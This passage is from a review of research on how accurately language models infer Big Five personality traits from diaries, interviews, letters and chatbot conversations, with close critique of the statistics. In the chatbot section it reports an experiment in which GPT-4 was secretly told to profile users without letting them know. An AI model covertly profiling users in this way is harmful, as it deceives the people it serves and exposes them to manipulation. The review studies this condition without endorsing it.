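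Derner and colleagues report a "positivity bias": GPT-3.5 tended to rate people as extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and open. Of the 168 letters by people who rated themselves low on extraversion, GPT-3.5 scored between 0 and 13 as low, depending on the wording of the prompt, while the human raters scored 57 and 32 as low. Of the 200 letters by people high in neuroticism, GPT-3.5 identified between 11 and 62, and the human raters identified 120 and 81. Evidence of this bias is weaker for openness, because three of the four prompts produced lower average scores than the writers had given themselves.

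In Derner and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had a smaller average error than the human raters on most traits. Its scores clustered near where most people place themselves, which kept the error low, but their correlations with self-report were mostly negligible. They exceeded 0.2 only for extraversion in the apologies, agreeableness in the complaints and conscientiousness in the holiday letters. Five traits, four letters and four prompts gave 80 correlations, so some of these may be due to chance. The human raters' correlations were no better.

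Derner and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the fine-tuning of chatbots on human feedback, which favours positive or neutral replies. This can't be the full explanation, because Peters and Matz used the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on Facebook posts and got unflattering scores, too low for agreeableness and conscientiousness and too high for neuroticism. The OpenAI models are also inconsistent across kinds of text. GPT-4o overrated neuroticism on the student essays by the equivalent of about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while GPT-4 underrated it by about 1.6 in the chatbot experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz.

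To correct the scores, a researcher therefore needs questionnaire answers from people who wrote the same kind of text, and has to score that text with the same model and prompt. They can't just subtract a fixed amount that someone else has measured.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The most favourable results so far come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), which used speech from two groups of people. One group said whatever was on their minds in a longer recording, and the other kept a daily video diary.

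In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) describe the diary group, 108 people aged 18 to 40 recruited through flyers and a clinical research registry. Every day for two or three weeks, an app asked them to spend about a minute describing the most significant event of their day, including what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. They recorded 15 diaries on average, at about 120 words each. The total of about 1,800 words per person is around half of what Peters and Matz had from each Facebook user.

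Wright and colleagues gave the transcripts to seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. They told each model to answer personality questions as the speaker would, rather than give an expert's rating. Role-play alone is unlikely to explain the strong results. Popa and colleagues tried four prompts on the essays, and the one that told GPT-4 and Mixtral to answer 50 questionnaire items as the writer was the least accurate for both models.

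The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, three established benchmarks: ratings by other people, earlier machine-learning models built for the purpose, and ecological momentary assessment, in which people report several times a day on what they are doing and feeling. Agreement varied among the seven models and was highest when their scores were averaged.

The samples were small for a claim of this kind. With 108 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.55. For extraversion, the low end matches the accuracy of strangers in the meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, and the high end exceeds that of a family member. The two groups totaled a little over 160 people, so if all 108 diarists took part, only 50 or 60 people recorded streams of thought. The researchers had also recruited the diarists so that about half had a history of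 mental health treatment. Such a group probably varies more in neuroticism than the general population, which tends to raise correlations.

Besides predicting questionnaire answers, the scores were related to people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and to whether they had a psychiatric diagnosis or had sought treatment. This partly answers the objection that agreement with self-report shows only that the scores match people's self-image. But the diarists described their feelings and behaviour on the same days they filled in surveys about them, so some of the agreement on daily life is little more than the model finding answers stated in the text. The link with diagnoses is more informative, except where someone mentioned therapy in a diary. In later work on the same diaries, Ringwald and colleagues also scored psychopathology, and those scores had an average correlation of 0.42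 with self-report.

### The comparison with friends and family

The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, claims more than the study tested. It opens by suggesting that generative AI may understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends", then says the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or family's ratings did. Further down, it says the study did not test how AI compares with the judgments of friends or family.

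Both statements are possible because Wright and colleagues took the human figures from other research. They collected no ratings from anyone who knew their participants, and compared their correlations with published ones from other people who had taken other questionnaires. If the diarists varied more than those people, or answered a more reliable questionnaire, the models' correlations would be higher even if the models judged no one better than a friend could. In a fair test, the diarists' own friends would fill in the same questionnaire about them. Peters and Matz had ratings of this kind for their 68 Facebook users and found that neither the models nor the friends were clearly more accurate.

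The comparison with purpose-built models has the same weakness, and there is contrary evidence from a single sample. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used several methods to score a large set of open-ended answers. Scores agreed more closely with self-reports the more the researchers had customised the model, and zero-shot scores agreed least.

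### Why averaging several models helps

The gain from averaging is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose k models are equally good, each correlating with self-report at r₁, and their scores have the same spread. If any two models correlate with each other at c on average, then

r of the average = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Averaging several models' scores keeps what the models share and cancels part of what is specific to each. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that each model's scores correlate with self-report at 0.35 (r₁) and with each other model's scores at 0.7 (c). The average of seven models then correlates with self-report at 0.41. If c is 0.9, that correlation is only 0.37.

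Averaging repeated runs of one model improves accuracy little because the runs make similar mistakes. Their scores often correlate at around 0.9, so averaging three runs would raise an accuracy of 0.35 only to 0.36. Models from different companies make more varied mistakes, so averaging them helps more. Researchers can also do this without knowing in advance which model is best for a given kind of text. Picking the best model from its results and then reporting its accuracy on the same people would overstate that accuracy.

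Adding more models can't raise the correlation above r₁/√c, or 0.42 in the first example, because averaging doesn't remove the errors the models share. All these models have learned from much the same internet text, so if one rates people who swear as disagreeable, the others probably do too. Averaging can't explain all of the difference between Wright and colleagues' results and the earlier ones. With c at 0.7, seven models that each did as well as GPT-4o on the student essays would together reach 0.31, about the level of GPT-4 on Facebook posts.

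### Why a diary may reveal more than a post

Ringwald and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends partly on the text itself. When people can talk about anything, they choose what matters to them, such as a quarrel, a worry or a good afternoon with a friend, so what they say reveals a lot about them. The diary question also helps because it asks how people behaved and felt, which is close to the definition of a trait.

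A Facebook update averages 17 words and is written for an audience. It may be a joke or birthday wishes, with nothing about how the writer handled the day. The Czech letters were longer, but much of their content was assigned. Everyone had to write an apology and a complaint, so an apology revealed less about its writer than a voluntary one would have. Derner and colleagues cite earlier research which holds that readers can't judge neuroticism from text in which writers don't talk about themselves, and neuroticism was one of the two traits that couldn't be inferred from any of the letters.

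The student essays do not fit this explanation. They are also freely written, private and full of personal matters, yet GPT-4o reached only 0.24 to 0.28 on them, in a sample more than 20 times as large as the diary group. One difference is that each student wrote for 20 minutes on a single day, whereas the diaries cover about 15 days. By the earlier estimate, even a perfect reading of someone's state at one moment would correlate with their long-run average at only 0.42 to 0.57, while the average of 15 independent readings would correlate at 0.88 to 0.94. Facebook updates also cover many days but contain less about how the person felt or behaved.

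That does not explain the better agreement in Wright and colleagues' other group, whose streams of thought closely resemble the students' essays. Newer models, averaging and the questionnaires may each have contributed, and with so few people, chance may have too. Newer models alone may not explain it, given how poorly GPT-5 mini did on interview transcripts. To separate these causes, researchers would have to collect posts, essays and diaries from the same people and score them all with the same models.

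## Scoring interview transcripts, and what training adds

The poor results on interview transcripts come from a group at Kent State University, which has published several papers on the subject since January 2025. The papers all use the same collection of interviews, so their results are not independent of one another.

The interviews come from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The participants were 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults who had been through an injury or a traumatic event, 84 first-year college students and 53 other adults. Of these 555 people, 518 had completed the BFI-10. Participants answered three to five questions and could speak for up to three minutes on each. The transcripts average 2,955 words and range from 387 to 7,143.

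According to *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), interviewers asked people what they had done the day before, what it was like to deal with a particular difficulty in their life, how they had coped with it, and what bad and good events they had experienced in the past two weeks. The difficulty was the job for first responders, the illness or injury for patients, and the challenges of early adulthood for students.

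### Prompting without training

The earliest paper, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), covered 102 people, probably the firefighters, of whom 94% were men. GPT-4o's zero-shot scores correlated with self-reports at between −0.06 for conscientiousness and 0.18 for agreeableness.

The paper nevertheless concludes that accuracy improves when the model first fills in the ten BFI-10 items and a formula then computes the traits. Its evidence is the gap between the average inferred score and the average self-report, which shrank in seven of ten comparisons and grew in the other three. But the two averages could match exactly even if the model could not tell people apart.

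Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, extended the test to all 518 people and four models: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, and Llama and DeepSeek models with 70 billion parameters each. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 mini. The highest for any single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". A preprint of the study, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, suggests that people often mention laziness outright, for example by saying that they procrastinate. All four models had slightly negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable".

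The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason in steps before it answers. They told the models to summarise the emotional tone, pick out cues to each trait, justify the scores and then state them. This barely changed the correlations with self-report, but it reduced agreement between three of the models from 0.54–0.76 to 0.11–0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

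Longer transcripts did not reliably help either. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. In this test, correlations were highest with the first 1,000 words, and the full transcript gave larger errors on several traits.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test with GPT-5 mini in their October 2026 study and found correlations from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness. Under the normality assumption used earlier, even a correlation of 0.16 means the model places only 55% of people on the correct side of the average.

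### Three ways of training

The October 2026 study also trained several models on 414 of the participants and tested them on the other 104. It used three methods.

*Embedding regression* leaves the language model unchanged. An embedding model converts each transcript into a long list of numbers, 3,072 of them for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A regression then learns a weight for each number, much as the older models learned weights for patterns of likes. With more numbers than people, an ordinary regression would largely fit noise. Ridge regression counters this by penalising large weights. It minimises

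Σ(y − ŷ)² + α × Σb²

where y is the self-reported score, ŷ the predicted one, the b's are the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains a small addition to a language model and leaves its original weights, the tables of numbers that make up most of the model, unchanged. To each original table W it adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so the model calculates with W + BA. The rank is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, rank 8 means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zhu and colleagues applied LoRA to Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and to RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that had to read the transcripts in chunks.

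*Supervised fine-tuning* taught GPT-4.1 mini to write out the five self-reported scores itself. The researchers did this twice with identical settings.

The table shows correlations with self-report. The LoRA column is for RoBERTa at rank 8, and the embedding column is for text-embedding-3-large.

| Trait | Zero-shot GPT-5 mini | Chain-of-thought GPT-5 mini | LoRA | Embedding regression | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, two runs |
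|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42, 0.40 |

The difference between GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini does not explain the gain from fine-tuning, because GPT-4.1 mini without fine-tuning reached 0.25 for conscientiousness and 0.13 for agreeableness on the same people. Fine-tuning did not help with every trait. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini did not predict openness, while the much smaller RoBERTa reached about 0.25 at all three ranks tested. Llama 2 scored 0.33 for agreeableness, its best result, and close to zero for conscientiousness.

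With 104 test participants, the best result, 0.72, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.80. The study used a single 80/20 split, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that another split could have given different results. The second fine-tuning run shows how much the results vary when the training is repeated, but not how much they would vary with different test participants. Cross-validation, which the 2013 study of likes used, would have been a better check.

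The October study's results also conflict with those of an earlier paper on the same 518 people. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used ridge regression with OpenAI's smaller text-embedding-3-small and reported correlations of 0.07 for conscientiousness and 0.12 for agreeableness. In the October study, the same embedding model and type of regression gave 0.48 and 0.45, and the paper does not discuss the change. Different test participants could account for part of it, but the change for conscientiousness seems too large to be chance. Several of the RoBERTa results are identical to three decimals in both papers, which suggests that at least those tests used the same people.

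### Why prompting did worse than in the diary study

Zero-shot scores agreed moderately with self-report for diaries and streams of thought, but hardly at all for the interviews. The limited reliability of the short questionnaire, the BFI-10, explains at most part of this gap. Its alpha was 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. If a model's scores correlated at 0.40 with a questionnaire as reliable as the BFI-2, then by the attenuation formula their correlation with the BFI-10 should still be about 0.28 for openness and 0.36 for conscientiousness. GPT-5 mini's actual correlations were −0.03 and 0.16.

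Zhu and colleagues suggest that the interview format matters, because the diarists and stream-of-thought speakers had more freedom to choose their topics. But the diarists also had a set question, so what the interviewers asked about may matter more. Everyone interviewed had to describe a hardship, and a firefighter describing a fatal fire will sound distressed whether or not they are an anxious person.

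An unusual week can mislead a model. One student, interviewed during sorority recruitment, talked about parties, friends and group events. GPT-5 mini rated their extraversion at 4.5, near the top of the scale, but the student's self-report was 2.0. The model gave this score even though its explanation included a warning that recruitment week strongly shapes behaviour. Zhu and colleagues see this as confusing a temporary state with a lasting trait. A diary kept over two or three weeks would probably have included some quieter days.

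The choice of models explains less. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini are small, inexpensive models, but the larger Llama and DeepSeek models did no better. GPT-4o, which reached about 0.27 on student essays, also did poorly on the 102 interviews. Averaging seven models improved the results in the diary study, but it would do little for scores this weak. If four models each correlate 0.15 with self-report and 0.65 with one another, their average correlates only 0.17 with self-report.

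The prompts also differed, and most of the Kent State ones asked for an expert's rating instead of role-play. Nobody has tried both kinds of prompt on the interviews, though role-play did not help on the student essays. The 2025 benchmark also removed punctuation and common words such as "the" and "not" before scoring, which could have removed useful cues. The October study gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and got about the same results.

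Much of the absolute error comes from poor calibration, meaning scores that are too high or too low overall. The prompted models rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious, and GPT-5 mini's average error on both traits exceeded 1.4 points. Shifting everyone's scores by the same amount does not change r, so poor calibration could lower the correlations only if a model gave so many people nearly the same high score that the scores barely varied.

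The most plausible explanation is a noisy questionnaire combined with a single conversation about unusual events. Testing this would require interviews and diaries from the same people.

### Recognising the group instead of the person

If the five pooled groups differ in their average scores, a trained model can do well without judging anyone's personality, by learning to recognise each person's group and predicting that group's average. The groups should be easy to recognise, because people talk at length about the difficulty that brought them into the study. One participant's answer, for example, begins with what it is like to be a firefighter.

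Here is an invented example with four firefighters and four students. The numbers are conscientiousness scores from 1 to 5.

| Group | Self-reports | Model's estimate for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 3.0, 3.5, 4.5, 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Students | 1.5, 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 | 2.5 |

The model gives all firefighters one score and all students another, so it cannot distinguish between people within either group. Its correlation with self-report is still 0.69, close to the results for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. When a model predicts only group averages, the correlation equals the square root of the share of variance that lies between groups. Here that share is 47%, and √0.47 ≈ 0.69. A zero-shot model has no access to these averages, so it cannot use them to raise its correlation.

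To reach 0.72 by this route alone, differences between the groups would have to make up 52% of the variance in conscientiousness, which would be remarkable. But a model can also combine group recognition with some real ability to judge individuals. If it weights the two optimally,

r = √(g + (1 − g) × w²)

where g is the share of variance between groups and w is the model's correlation with self-report within each group. With g at 40% and w at 0.44, r is 0.72. The model would then be about as accurate within a group as a family member in the meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, which is good but much less startling.

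Zhu and colleagues report no test for this. They caution that findings from pooled groups may not apply equally to each group, but they don't report correlations within groups or a baseline that predicts from group membership alone. They could also train on four groups and test on the fifth, so that the model couldn't learn the average for the group it is scoring.

Some published figures fit the idea that the groups differ. On the pooled data, prompted models placed nearly 300 too many people in the top band for conscientiousness. In the study of 102 people, who were probably firefighters, GPT-4o's average for that trait was only about 0.35 points from the average self-report. This group may rate itself higher on conscientiousness than the other groups do, though the studies also used different models and prompts. If the five original studies administered or coded the questionnaire differently,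 a trained model could exploit that too.

The accuracy for conscientiousness is also suspiciously high. The self-report scale had an alpha of 0.69, so a correlation of 0.72 implies one of about 0.86 between the model's scores and an error-free self-report. When the researchers trained the text-embedding-3-small regression on just 82 people, it reached a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.37 for the Facebook model that Park and colleagues had trained on 66,732 users. A sample of 82 could be enough to learn to recognise a few groups, but learning subtle signs of personality should take many more examples.

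Averaged across traits, the regression did no better with 414 training participants (0.27) than with 82 (0.31). This could also reflect group recognition, but Zhu and colleagues suggest it happened because they never adjusted the ridge penalty to the amount of data.

The earlier regression result is evidence against this explanation. If group membership were such a strong clue, the same embeddings should have revealed it in the regression too, but they gave only 0.07 for conscientiousness. But until someone publishes results within each group, 0.72 and 0.63 are best treated as accuracy for this mixture of people. They do not show that the model could rank people nearly as well within a single group, such as firefighters or students.

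### Other comparisons of training and prompting

There is better evidence that training helps in general, though the size of the gain is uncertain. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that fine-tuned models were the most valid and zero-shot models the least, although every method had some validity. Models trained to predict direct evaluations of the answers instead of self-reports achieved an average correlation of 0.83, so models can learn to reproduce an evaluation of a text very accurately. Much of the difficulty in predicting self-reports is presumably that a few answers contain only part of what people know about themselves.

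The same study found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about that trait. This supports the view that the problem with the Kent State interviews was which questions the interviewers asked, rather than the use of set questions.

Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, compared training and prompting on 935,102 Reddit posts by people with known Big Five scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average squared error was 527 for a neural network trained on OpenAI embeddings and 766 for zero-shot GPT-4o. The trained network's error was therefore 31% lower. The paper gives this figure as 45%, which is how much higher GPT-4o's error was. Squared error, like absolute error, favours the trained network because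 it has learned the general level of the scores.

The Reddit results may also be inflated because models could recognise individual users. The posts came from at most 1,568 users, or about 600 posts each, and the researchers treated every post as an independent sample. They don't describe keeping each user's posts in the same set when they split the data. If the same people appear in both the training and test sets, a model can learn someone's favourite topics and phrases, recognise them in a new post, and repeat the score it saw in training. Its test accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on strangers.

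*Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. It used a 240-item questionnaire and life-story interviews from a single research project with about 1,400 adults aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area. Testing was by five-fold cross-validation, with each participant in only one fold. The transcripts averaged 2,513 words, a little shorter than the Kent State ones.

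Ordinary fine-tuning of five models explained between 1% and 25% of the variance in self-reported personality. Hussain and colleagues did much better by first fine-tuning RoBERTa on overlapping passages of each interview, then freezing it and training a second network on the sequence of passage representations it produced. This method explained 30% of the variance for openness and conscientiousness, 43% for agreeableness, 50% for extraversion and 52% for neuroticism, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.55 to 0.72.

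These results make high accuracy from a single interview more believable, although the gain from the second step is so large that it needs replication. Ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa had explained only 19% for neuroticism. The traits also rank differently than in the Kent State results. Conscientiousness, the easiest trait for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, was one of the two hardest here, and openness was predictable after all. Hussain and colleagues did not test a zero-shot model on these interviews, so it is unknown how much of this accuracy prompting alone could have achieved.

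## Inferring personality from conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a model reading finished posts, diaries or interview transcripts, a chatbot can affect what people write by asking them questions. Asking questions that lead people to reveal information about a trait is called elicitation, and it makes a large difference to accuracy.

### What the chatbot asks

The cleanest evidence comes from the 566-person GPT-4 experiment by Peters and colleagues. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions:

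- *Assessment:* have a natural conversation, get to know the user and rate them on the Big Five, but "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them".
- *Acquaintance:* have a natural conversation and get a sense of the user's character, as if meeting them for the first time.
- *Assistant:* "You are a helpful assistant."

Each participant also received one of two instructions at random: to talk as they would with a person they had just met, or to use the chatbot as they would normally use something like ChatGPT. This made six groups of about 94 people each.

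GPT-4 later rated every transcript with the same scoring prompt, so any difference in accuracy between the groups comes from the conversations. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4's ratings and self-reported BFI-2 scores, averaged over the two user instructions.

| Trait | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
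| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.218 | 0.117 |

Under the normality assumption used earlier, these averages mean the model places 65%, 57% and 54% of people on the correct side of the average.

The instructions given to users made little difference. With the assessing chatbot, the average correlation was 0.438 for people told to have a conversation and 0.448 for those free to do as they liked. The chatbot apparently got people to talk about themselves even when they could have used it for something else. The chatbot's own instructions, which users never saw, did make a difference, and any company that runs a chatbot can add a few such sentences.

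The number of messages was fixed but their length was not, so part of the advantage may come from people writing more when the chatbot shows interest in them. The gain was smallest for agreeableness, perhaps because politeness shows even in a request for help with a spreadsheet. Worry and sociability are less likely to come up unless someone asks about them.

With about 94 people per group, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.59, so the ranking of the traits is unreliable. Agreeableness, for example, reached 0.47 in one of the two assessment groups and 0.25 in the other. The assessment instruction's advantage over the other two is much more reliable because it appears for all five traits. The acquaintance instruction also did better than the assistant instruction on every trait, but the difference on any single trait could be due to chance.

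The group closest to everyday use had a plain assistant and no instruction to converse. Its average correlation was 0.109, and the 95% confidence interval for every trait included zero. Peters and colleagues point out that people who come to a chatbot with a real problem might reveal more about their lives than people paid to try one out. Researchers can test this with logs of real use.

### How to read the 0.44

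An average of 0.44 is well above the 0.31 that GPT-4 reached on Facebook posts, and about equal to the raw figure for family members in the meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones. But the assessing chatbot may have worked partly as an informal questionnaire. If it asks someone how they deal with stress, they might answer that they worry about everything. Minutes later, they answer a BFI-2 item about whether they worry a lot. The two answers will agree, so the model can predict the second self-report from the first without any insight into the person's character.

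The short gap between the chat and the self-rating also means that a passing state can affect both. Someone having a miserable day may sound anxious in the chat and then rate themselves as more anxious. This raises the correlation but gives the model no information about their lasting character.

A company or campaign that wants a profile has little reason to care whether the chatbot deduced a trait or got the user to state it. The distinction matters more for claims about what models can detect in text that people wrote for other reasons, and the assistant column is the relevant one for those claims.

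### What users noticed

After the chat, participants rated it from 1 to 7 on six points: how natural, pleasant and engaging it was, how good the chatbot's questions and answers were, and how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Peters and colleagues found no systematic pattern of significant differences between the assessing and the acquainting chatbot, and concluded that practitioners can seek personality-relevant information without alienating users.

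That is broadly right, though slightly too favorable. Among people told to have a conversation, the assessing chatbot scored 0.2 to 0.5 lower than the acquainting chatbot on all six points. Its questions averaged 5.9, compared with 6.3. Among people free to use the chatbot as they liked, the differences were at most 0.2, with some favoring each chatbot. The plain assistant scored much lower than both on its questions, at about 3.8, and also seemed less natural and less humanlike. It scored higher only on the quality of its answers.

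None of the six points covered whether people suspected they were being assessed. The ratings show that the questions did not put people off, but some people may still have guessed what the questions were for.

Accuracy was similar across most demographic groups. The researchers pooled all six conditions and compared correlations for each of the five traits by sex, age, race, education and income, making 25 comparisons. Two differences were significant, both between people earning under $50,000 and those earning more. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.24 in the lower-income group and 0.06 in the higher-income group, and for agreeableness it was 0.32 and 0.14, respectively. One or two significant differences would be expected by chance in that many comparisons.

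The experiment used a very old model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Peters and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because they used simple prompts and short conversations. A current model would probably ask better follow-up questions. It is less clear that a current model would do much better in the assistant condition, where the text may contain little information about personality. None of the newer studies below randomly assigns instructions, so this experiment remains the best estimate of how much elicitation improves accuracy, though not of how accurate a chatbot can now be.

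### Guided conversations

A small University of Tartu study, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model and much more directed questions. In it, 33 people each held 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Each conversation opened with a fixed question, and there were four questions for each trait. One question for agreeableness was about the last time the person had disagreed with someone, and one for neuroticism was about a recent mistake.

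The researchers wrote the questions to draw out behaviour instead of self-description. They preferred "Tell me about the last time you disagreed with someone" to "How do you handle conflict?" because a hypothetical question invites an idealised answer. The chatbot could ask a follow-up if the first reply was vague, but had to stop once it had a concrete example. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts together and scored the five traits, so an early guess about someone could not influence what the chatbot asked next.

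Correlations with the 50-item IPIP questionnaire were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. The average, 0.46, is about what GPT-4 achieved with the assessment instruction. With only 33 people, the confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness.

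The choice of questions may partly explain the result for extraversion. The researchers checked their questions against the IPIP questionnaire to minimise overlap, but one of their four extraversion questions is "How do you feel about being the center of attention?", and the IPIP has an item about not minding being the centre of attention.

Matšenas and colleagues also call the chat and questionnaire scores "statistically equivalent" for three traits because the averages did not differ significantly. With a sample of 33, they could easily have missed a real difference, as they acknowledge.

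Participants then saw both sets of scores and rated the accuracy of each, on average, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence that the chatbot's scores were accurate, because the two sets agreed only moderately. When they differed widely for the same person, they could not both be right, yet participants were generally satisfied with both.

### Chatbots as interviewers

Industrial psychologists were using chatbots to infer personality before GPT-4. In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected free-text answers from online interviews with a chatbot and used machine learning to turn features of the text into personality scores. More than a thousand undergraduates took part, according to Lubag (2024) in *Understanding ourselves through AI*. This older method relies on a model trained for the task, so the results show more about how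 much information on personality such interviews contain than about how well a chatbot can infer it without such training.

The scores were reasonably reliable and agreed well with self-reports. However, *Beyond personality tests*, a summary by the consultancy Master-HR, lists relatively poor discriminant validity (the ability to keep different traits apart) and a weak relationship with outside criteria. The Facebook model by Park and colleagues also had poor discriminant validity. The chatbot scores still helped to predict students' academic performance beyond what their admission test and self-reported personality predicted.

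Traits were also hard to separate in later interview studies. *Beyond Scales and Essays* compared personality scores from questionnaires, short essays and a chatbot interview. The essay and interview scores agreed well with the questionnaire scores overall but distinguished less clearly between traits. Adding the chatbot scores somewhat improved predictions of how people rated their own health and job performance.

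In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues use two theories to explain why the questions matter so much. Trait activation theory holds that people express a trait when the situation calls for it. A question about working with colleagues gives an agreeable person a chance to describe agreeable behaviour, while a question about filing does not. The realistic accuracy model adds that a judge can get a trait right only if relevant behaviour occurs and the judge can see it, notices it and uses it correctly. Well-chosen questions help with the first two steps, while a better language model helps mainly with the last.

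This fits the GPT-4 experiment, where accuracy was nearly four times as high in the assessment condition as in the assistant condition, even though the judge was the same.

Sylvara and colleagues also found that people typed shorter answers to a chatbot than others gave in spoken interviews, which leaves any judge fewer clues. They had a chatbot ask 218 Americans (130 students and 88 working adults) job-interview questions, and compared the typed answers with 203 spoken interviews from an earlier Swiss study. The Swiss participants said significantly more, even though their interviewers had told them to keep their answers brief. Zero-shot scores from a language model performed comparably to human ratings of the chatbot interviews, but again did not separate the traits well.

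For comparison, Sylvara and colleagues cite the Swiss study, in which the human interviewers' ratings correlated with self-reports at between 0.18 for agreeableness and 0.45 for extraversion. GPT-4 did at least as well in the assessment condition, although the settings differ. The Swiss participants were practising for real job applications and had a strong reason to present themselves well, and the interviewers could not ask follow-up questions.

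### Questions meant for something else

The chatbot's questions do not have to be about personality. In an Auburn University dissertation, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, Li (2026) used transcripts in which a chatbot asked 133 people about their vocational interests. Both trained models and large language models scored the transcripts for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence.

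For personality and intellect, scores from questions about something else were about as valid as scores from questions written to measure those traits, and in some cases more valid. For emotional intelligence, the trained models' scores were less valid when the questions were about something else, but the language models did better. Li concludes that one set of questions might measure several traits.

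This conflicts with the earlier finding, from the study of fine-tuned models, that answers to questions about a particular trait predict that trait better. But it need not conflict with the GPT-4 experiment, because whether people are asked about themselves at all may matter more than the exact topic. People asked what kind of work they enjoy have to talk about themselves, and may mention that they hate meetings or like to plan ahead. They don't have to do this when they ask an assistant to fix a formula.

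Auburn has embargoed the dissertation until August 2031, and its abstract gives no correlations, so it is hard to judge how far to trust this result. With 133 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.45, so two sets of questions could look comparable and still differ substantially.

### Real ChatGPT logs

In all the studies above, people talked to a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) instead used the logs of people who had talked to ChatGPT for their own purposes. The 668 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, shared 62,090 chats, an average of 93 each, and took a personality test.

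The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the small version of the older language model also used in the interview studies, to sort users into three levels of each trait. Despite the study's title, they did not ask a chatbot to estimate anyone's personality. The study tests whether a model can learn to infer personality from ordinary logs when it has hundreds of labelled examples. It does not test whether ChatGPT could do the same without training, or whether it does so while answering questions.

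The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases but not all. The paper's main example is extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative gain, not a gain of 44 percentage points or an accuracy of 44%, and the abstract does not give the baseline.

With three classes, random guessing is right a third of the time, and always naming the most common class is right at least that often. The baseline is therefore at least 33%, and a 44% relative gain brings accuracy to at least 48%. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives 61% as the highest accuracy in the study. If that maximum covers the extraversion result, the baseline was at most 61/1.44, or 42%. In that case, the model classified between 48% and 61% of cases correctly, compared with 33% to 42% for the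 baseline.

If the three classes were equal in size and the model predicted each equally often, an accuracy of 48% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 under the normality assumption. That is as good as GPT-4 with the assessment instruction, and far better than the 0.09 GPT-4 achieved for extraversion as a plain assistant.

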